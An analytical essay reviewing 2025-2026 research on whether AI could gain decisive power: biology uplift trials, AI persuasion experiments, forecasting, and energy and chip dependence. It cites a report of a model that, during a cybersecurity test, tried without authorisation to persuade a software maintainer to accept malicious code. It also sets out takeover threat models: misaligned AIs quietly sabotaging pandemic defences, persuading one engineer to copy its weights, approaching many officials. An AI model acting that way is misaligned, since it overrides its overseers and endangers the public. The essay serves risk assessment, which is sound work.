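A model's high score doesn't measure what a person can do with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology difficult problems to solve at a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Some participants worked with several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The AI group also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

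The comparison with experts is less fair than the one between the two groups of novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Only ten people, all from fields such as philosophy and English, did the written and multiple-choice tasks. More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were failing to get the best out of the models.

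In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. When researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models could identify a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People consulting those models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Participants left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the models gave. To be trusted as a doctor, an AI would have to ask good questions as well as know the answers.

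### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence about physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five harmless tasks that modelled parts of a virologist's work. Participants received safety training but no technical help. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

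| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters for those tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Kept human cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept human cells growing, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but it seemed to help people make progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and the AI group succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a substantial hindrance, to 2.62.

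So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Suppose a novice had a 40% chance at each of the three core tasks without AI and a 50% chance with it. The chance of completing all three would roughly double, from 6.4% to 12.5%, or from about five people in a group this size to about ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The result is good evidence against the very large benefit that some people feared from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that they gave no benefit.

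One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing it. The author warns that such trials measure both what a model can do and how well people use it. Someone with months to learn, or with better software built around the model, might get more from it. Developers released four new leading models while the trial was running, so the author suggests running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading written biology tests cost to develop.

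### Why the results differ

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by doing a thing rather than reading about it. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still burn the sauce. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show what text can only describe. Novices may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. OpenAI gives another reason in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a test it introduced in November 2026. Many earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which are often much clearer than everyday laboratory results.

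Poor planning was also part of the problem, along with clumsy hands. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with planning at a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had asked for the right ones, but many of them had asked for several options and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 went to the bench with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

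That puts success at the physical stage at 41% rather than 21%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better at the physical work. Even so, much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that needed no laboratory skill, and better models can fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

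*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody should rely on inexperience for protection. One result in the trial supports this view. More than half of the novices grew human cells with only the internet, although the task was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. However, more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core tasks as a whole.

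Planning a complete experiment remains hard for the best models. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems 50 routine planning tasks based on real laboratory notebooks, and used a simulator to check whether each plan would produce exactly what the scientist had asked for. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a valid plan in 27.0% of its attempts (95% interval 19.8% to 34.6%). Failed plans often contained much correct work but also one or two fatal mistakes.

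GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once in ten attempts. If every attempt at every task had had the same 27% chance of success, it would have solved about 48. The model therefore has specific weaknesses that retrying does not fix. In a separate set of design tasks, 38 of 39 submissions for one experiment had four of the five necessary parts right but left out the fifth, a comparison needed to rule out another explanation. Human scientists also make planning mistakes, which Sivakumar and colleagues say may take days or weeks to discover. In a real lab, identifying the one good plan out of ten could take months.

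Models can also learn from laboratory experiments that people run for them. OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds, basing each new suggestion on the previous results. Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment themselves. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and dealt with several breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved DNA but no living cells or animals.

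A hostile AI could hire or deceive a trained technician instead of relying on a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Trials of skilled people doing laboratory work would therefore be more informative for this argument than further trials of beginners. The METR post calls for work on these trials to begin now, and predicts that they will be much harder to run.

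### A drug found with AI

Insilico Medicine, a company with expert staff and plenty of money, used AI to develop rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. One AI program found a protein for the drug to block, and another designed the molecule. *AI Meets IPF*, a commentary on the research, calls this the first time a drug has looked promising in a Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, after AI found both the drug and its target.

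The medical news site AJMC reports that the company took 18 months to find the molecule, and 30 months from the start of the search to the end of the first safety tests in people. In the Phase 2a trial that followed, 54 patients received the drug and 17 a placebo. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Only 18 patients were assigned to that dose, which had the best result of the three tested, so a larger trial may well find a smaller benefit.

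Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of that larger trial, known as Phase 3, in July. About 320 people will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

AI shortened the search for the target and the molecule. It cannot shorten the 52-week trial, which measures how patients' lungs are doing after a year. If the 18 months of searching had taken an afternoon, the drug would have reached patients about a year and a half sooner, but the trials would have taken just as long. This is an example of Luuk's point about slow experiments. AI might still help recruit patients faster or find an early sign in the blood that predicts the later result, but showing that the sign is reliable would itself require a long trial.

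### Harm that spreads and protection that does not

Medicine is slow largely because doctors must show that a treatment works and does little harm. An attacker doesn't have to show either, so they don't have to wait for a Phase 3 trial. An infectious disease also spreads by itself, while people have to design and test a vaccine, then manufacture and deliver every dose.

COVID-19 vaccines took far longer to test, manufacture and distribute than to design. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. By the end of March, the virus had reached most of the world. Western regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, after months of trials, and a year later most people in the poorest countries had still not had a dose. A superintelligence could have saved at most two days on the design.

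This asymmetry is the best reason to think that biological knowledge could favour an attacker even if both sides had it, but it is limited because an attacker faces the same difficulties in the lab as everyone else and cannot easily control a disease once it is spreading. People also change their behaviour when they see others fall ill, and defenders can put some protections in place before a disease appears.

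**Buterin's case for defence.** Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made that last point in July 2025 in a response to *AI 2027*. In one ending of that scenario, a superintelligent AI uses engineered disease to kill almost everybody in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's lead author, reposted Buterin's essay and answered it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

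Buterin objects that in the scenario, one side gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters and sensors. He suggests cleaner indoor air, constant testing so that people learn within hours if they have an unfamiliar infection, and better ways to strengthen the immune system, including vaccines that are easy to make locally.

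He also roughly estimates that better air might cut transmission fourfold, early warnings threefold, and even a crude boost to immunity 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A disease dies out if each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other on average. Measles is one of the most infectious diseases known, and the usual estimate is that each infected person passes it on to 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop it.

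The figures are guesses, and they depend on nearly everyone having the equipment. If better air reached only half of the places where people infect one another, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the total reduction would be about 7-fold. Each person with measles would still infect around two others, and the outbreak would grow. Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous in any case, but that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position from attacking.

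Kokotajlo agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, that careful preparation could defeat any particular form of attack, and that defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive. His main objection is that, in the scenario, the most capable AIs would do the preparing. All of them are misaligned, but the companies and governments that use them trust them. They could fund many impressive defensive projects and quietly neglect the ones that would stop them. A trustworthy AI six months behind might be too late, and might overlook a strategy that the leading AI had found.

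A country whose people and power grid survived the first attack would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, replied that six months matters less if it takes years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. To check for sabotage, he proposed asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 best defensive projects, and being suspicious if the AI misses a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because the AI's choices might look merely different from what people would have preferred, and the few employees who suspected sabotage would struggle to persuade the rest.

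Buterin and Kokotajlo now disagree less about biology than about whether several independent groups will have capable AI they can trust. Buterin's defences work well if they do, but Kokotajlo does not expect that to be the case. Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about defences that nobody has invented yet, since people might need the most advanced AI to invent them. His argument is less convincing for air filters and ventilation, which engineers already understand and could install long before any such AI exists, though they may not do so. Some governments have begun to spend money on preparation. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), a new laboratory will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments.

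## Experiments on persuasion and social prediction

Vaccines and air filters protect people only if governments pay for them and the public uses them. The argument includes social science among its four fields partly because an AI that could persuade a country not to fund or use such defences wouldn't have to defeat them.

The evidence is strongest on persuading individuals. Researchers have tested this in large, careful experiments, and the newest models beat human experts. The evidence on social prediction is mixed, since models forecast the results of some social experiments well, but nobody forecasts well how individual lives will turn out. Almost no studies have directly tested whether AI can steer institutions such as parliaments, ministries and companies.

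### Persuading individuals

In early experiments, AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, although results varied a lot from study to study. The models it covered, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the person, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. This means GPT-4 was the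 better persuader in 64% (1.81/2.81) of comparisons that were not ties, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 72%. GPT-4 without the facts did not clearly beat people.

GPT-4's advantage seemed to come from the personal facts, but the evidence for this is now weaker. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts is no longer statistically significant.

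The human debaters had no financial stake in the result, so they may not have tried very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, often cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name) paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. People working alone got about 30 out of 100 answers wrong. That rose to 38 when a human argued for the wrong answer, and to 45 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people at misleading quiz takers but not clearly better overall.

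This experiment comes close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, since quiz takers lost money when they believed Claude. But their prediction compares AI with trained people, and the human persuaders here had no training, so the result doesn't refute it.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents for the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which involved 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift compared with that of people who had a neutral chat about something else.

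| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 earlier conversations each, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 |
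| AI models | An instruction to rely on information | 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the AI still led by 4.1 points in that experiment. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Of every 100 people who initially opposed a policy, 48 supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type of persuader. Not all of these shifts were large, because someone who began at 45 on the scale had to move only a few points to change sides.

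In the fourth experiment, people could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be less than two or much more than three.

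AI can also get people to take political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated, so the conversations that change people's opinions may not be the ones that make them act.

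When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added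 less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

So the models won by supplying more information than a person can, not through deep insight into the person they were talking to. In the contest with experts, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

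The information isn't always true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, they rated only 62% as accurate when they told it to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying did not seem to explain its success, since telling another model to invent facts made that model no more persuasive. But in the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that they had heard lies.

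Bigger models are more persuasive, but the returns are modest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing for training adds about 1.6 points. Later training matters more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Having a second model predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would be most convincing raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

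Adding facts must stop working at some point, because people have to read them. The AI gained about 4 points by going from 12 claims to 37. If each tripling has the same effect, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims. The AI already writes about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, and three times as many would take well over 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. This rough extrapolation suggests that there is a limit to how persuasive a single text conversation can be. An AI might get around the limit by choosing better arguments, or by talking to the same person every day for a year. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

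### From volunteers to wary people

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most had little reason to resist persuasion. An AI opponent would have to persuade people who were suspicious of it.

Knowing that a persuader is an AI may not protect people much. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and moved further towards its position, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The result may not hold for more serious topics, such as war, where people may argue harder.

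Catching an AI in a lie seems to protect people better. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. When quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders saw no such drop. This effect would help people facing an AI that lies often and gets caught, but not one that gives honest advice for years and lies once, when it matters, because they would have no earlier lies to learn from.

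The experiments also left out rival advisers. In politics, the other side responds, and it can use AI too. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that competing messages of similar strength tend to cancel each other out. If that holds for AI, superhuman persuasion would decide a dispute only when one side had it, or when one company supplied both sides' advisers.

Some evidence comes from national elections, where the stakes are higher. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study in which AI talked to voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and shifted their preferences several times as much as a typical political advertisement does. But political advertisements have little effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on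 Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

Tadepalli mainly argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology, but there is no evidence that it works outside experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not out-persuade professionals in the real world. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, holding public attention and inventing new ideologies, and a 14-minute chat about policy tests very little of this.

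Much of the explanation may be that few people want to spend 15 minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot. Suppose 30 million people vote, and an AI gets 1% of them into such a conversation just before the election. If it persuades 10% of those people, it moves 30,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total. This could decide a very close election, but it falls far short of controlling a country.

The experiments could also understate what a hostile AI might do. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. A hostile AI could use both, along with bribes and threats that no ethics committee would approve in an experiment.

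### Predicting groups

An AI that can predict how a population will react could choose its arguments and timing far better. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on one version of this task by giving it descriptions of 70 survey experiments on Americans and asking it to predict the results. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, accounting for about 72% of the variation. It did at least as well on unpublished experiments, so it was not just repeating memorized answers.

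These experiments mostly measured how people responded to a short text in a survey, which is much simpler than how they respond to a blockade. Models also misjudge what changes people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online discussions in which people had confirmed that a reply changed their view. The models agreed with people about the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If an AI rehearsed its campaign on simulated citizens, their responses would therefore differ somewhat from those of real people.

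Entrants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probability of real events, such as a government falling by June, and are scored when the date arrives. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

AI forecasting has improved quickly from a poor start. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a 2023 test, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a strategy of answering 50% to every question. The following year, the combined forecasts of 12 models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people. On ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions and on which lower scores are better, the best models of 2024 scored 0.136 without help. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with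 excellent records in forecasting contests, scored 0.096. A forecaster who put the same probability on the right answer every time would need 63%, 65% and 69% to get these scores, so by this measure even the superforecasters led the models by only about six percentage points.

As of October 2025, superforecasters still led the best model on ForecastBench, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101 on a revised scoring method where lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with an interval from late 2025 to early 2028. That date has now arrived, so the older scores are not evidence that experts still lead. But matching superforecasters would not be enough for an AI to outmatch humans, because it would have to forecast much better than people who use AI forecasts themselves.

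The results of the Fragile Families Challenge, published by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, suggest that there is a limit to predicting individual lives that greater intelligence may not remove. The 160 research teams received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

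The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation shrinks the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best entries were barely better than a simple model that used four pieces of information.

The contest predates today's language models, and a better system might find patterns that the teams missed. But it's hard to see how it could find what the data did not contain, such as a car accident or a teacher who took an interest in the child. A system that could read everyone's messages would have much more data. An AI might also not need to predict individuals, because chance events partly cancel out in a large group, which is how insurers can profit without knowing who will crash.

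Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts, because drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another one. Suppose the chance of a jam is 80% if nobody hears a forecast, and each 10 points in a published forecast lowers the true chance by 6 points. A forecast of 80% would be badly wrong because it would reduce the chance to 32%, but a forecast of 50% would reduce it to 50% and so be correct. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can come true in this way if people's reactions are known and change smoothly with the forecast.

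An enemy can respond to a forecast by switching abruptly to a different plan. A general who learns that the other side expects an attack from the north can attack from the south, and then no forecast that the general hears about can be right. An AI can keep its forecast secret, but moving its forces north to act on it gives it away. If the general decides by tossing a coin, even a superintelligence will guess right only half the time. This limits how well an AI can outwit people, but less than it seems to, because people are bad at behaving randomly and a general short of fuel may have only one road to take.

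### Steering institutions

An institution has rules, records and members who disagree, so persuading one member is rarely enough to sway it. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI read the opinions of small groups of British people and write a statement that everyone in the group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The AI was helping people agree, not promoting its own policy. The other related evidence comes from games, such as Cicero's success at Diplomacy.

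No controlled experiment has tested whether an AI can get a ministry to change its policy, hold an alliance together or take over a company from within. Researchers can't randomly assign governments to be manipulated. There is therefore almost no evidence about AI's ability at such tasks, but this doesn't show that AI would fail at them.

Voting might magnify a persuader's advantage. Imagine a committee of nine, all opposed to a proposal that needs five votes. If a human persuader has a 30% chance of winning over each member, the proposal passes about 10% of the time. If the AI has a 48% chance, it passes about 45% of the time. But the calculation assumes that members decide separately, and real members would talk to one another, consult lawyers and worry about their careers.

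An AI also doesn't have to persuade most people if a few control what it needs. Persuading one engineer who can copy its weights, or one official who can approve a contract, might be enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, during a cybersecurity test, tried without authorisation to persuade the maintainer of a piece of public software to accept malicious code.

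An AI can also approach many people. If it has a 5% chance of persuading each of 50 well-placed people, the chance that at least one agrees is 92%. This is the best reason not to be reassured by small average effects, but it assumes that none of the others report the AI. If each person has a 5% chance of agreeing and a 20% chance of reporting the approach, the AI will succeed before the first report only one time in five. Banks and intelligence agencies already train staff to report such approaches and require two people to approve the most dangerous actions. These measures work less well against an AI that staff consult every day, because an attempt to influence them would look like ordinary advice.

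## Energy, hardware and physical dependence

However persuasive an AI becomes, somebody has to keep its computers running. Energy is one of the four fields of expertise in premise 4, but an AI could know a great deal about fuels, power stations and grids without being able to supply itself with electricity and hardware. People now build, own and repair the power systems and hardware it would need.

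### AI in energy systems

In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator to control a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor in which magnetic coils hold an extremely hot, electrically charged gas away from the walls. They then used the network to control all 19 coils of a real tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting them 10,000 times a second. In one test, the edge of the gas was on average 0.78 centimetres from the intended shape, about 3% of half the vessel's width.

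The Lausanne machine runs for only a few seconds at a time, though, and supplies no electricity. Better control removes one obstacle to fusion power, but people would still have to build the power stations.

AI has more modest uses on ordinary grids. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, describes systems that monitor transformers for signs of failure and get more use out of existing power lines. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. Those savings would be valuable, but they would not be a new source of energy. The estimate assumes that companies overcome the barriers to using AI, and energy companies told the IEA that the biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills.

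### What AI runs on

According to the IEA, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world use that year at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so the data centres' share was about 1.7%. The IEA expects their use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3% of the total. Data centres that specialise in AI are growing fastest, and their consumption rose by 50% in 2025.

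The largest AI data centers use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment as of November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI works mostly from satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

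Such a site can take years to build. The projects in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took, or are projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). A gigawatt typically cost about $30 billion. Equipment can also be slow to arrive. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years. The agency expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

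Chip production is even more concentrated than the data centres. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). To print the finest circuits, TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The American government wants domestic factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* cites a Reuters report in which Taiwan called a shift of that size "impossible".

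The chip is also only one part of the machine. *台灣高度集中的產業聚落優勢 AI巨頭為何離不開這座島嶼*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, cites NVIDIA's figures that each of its new Vera Rubin systems contains nearly two million components, which about 150 Taiwanese partners make in more than 350 factories. To replace its own hardware without human help, an AI would have to take over or duplicate much of this network, along with the mines and chemical plants that supply it.

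### How many AIs one site could run

The number of AI instances that a site can support depends on the model, the chips and the work. Suppose a site has exactly one gigawatt of power, including what it needs for cooling, and that:

- Every chip is a GB300, a recent NVIDIA model. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* estimates that each one needs 2.12 kilowatts, counting its share of the cooling, networking and supporting processors.
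- Every chip runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model whose weights are public.
- Each chip serves 57.5 agents at once, with each agent usually writing at least 30 tokens a second. This is NVIDIA's figure, from a test built on recorded programming sessions.
- The whole site serves agents, with no chips broken, idle or busy training new models.
- The programs and websites that the agents use run elsewhere, on other people's electricity.

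The site then has about 472,000 chips (1,000,000 ÷ 2.12) and runs about 27 million agents. Each agent uses about 37 watts, less than twice the power of a human brain. Eleven such sites would run about as many agents as Karnofsky imagined, although these agents are much less capable than his human-level workers.

NVIDIA's headline figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt would give 61 million agents. But Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which introduced the test, explains that the power measurement covers only the chips and their memory. NVIDIA also tuned its own system for the test. A separate estimate suggests the figure of 57.5 is still reasonable. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how fast the world's 3.4 million newest NVIDIA chips could run a different model. With 25,000 tokens of background material per request, this works out to about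 50 sessions per chip at a slightly higher speed.

Longer documents greatly reduce the number of agents the site could run. With 128,000 tokens of background, Epoch AI's estimate implies only about four sessions per chip, or about 2 million agents across the site, each using around 500 watts.

The amount of work the agents do is harder to estimate. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second without pausing writes about 2.6 million a day. The table shows how many people's work the 27 million agents could do, depending on how many tokens it takes to do one person's daily work.

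| Tokens per working day | Equivalent workers at one site |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 140 million |
| 10 million | 7 million |
| 100 million | 700,000 |

The first row uses Chan and colleagues' assumption about AI researchers. The others follow *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, which suggests that harder work might take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day because it needs more context and judgement. The 200-fold range matters more than any uncertainty about the chips.

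### When software outgrows its hardware

An AI could become more capable in principle than the available computers can support. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, represents this with a simple condition. An AI with capability x can run at time t only if

C_req(x) ≤ C_phys(t),

where C_req is the computing power that this level of capability requires and C_phys is the computing power that the infrastructure can supply. The requirement grows exponentially with capability. "Physical headroom", F, is C_phys divided by C_req at the moment when software alone would have produced a general AI system. If F is 8, the world has eight times the computing power it needs at that point. If F is below 1, the software is ready but nobody can run it.

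Burtsev assumes that a superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as a general AI system, and that the supply of computing grows by about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). Without physical limits, software in this scenario takes 11.8 years to get from general AI to superintelligence. The delays below follow from these assumptions if the shortage of computers doesn't slow software research.

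| Headroom F | Arrival of general AI | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On time | 11.8 years |
| 2 | On time | 15.6 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years late | 18.4 years |

Burtsev says that all of these inputs are illustrative, and the assumed growth looks slow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model is growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years, and none of the three cases would delay superintelligence.

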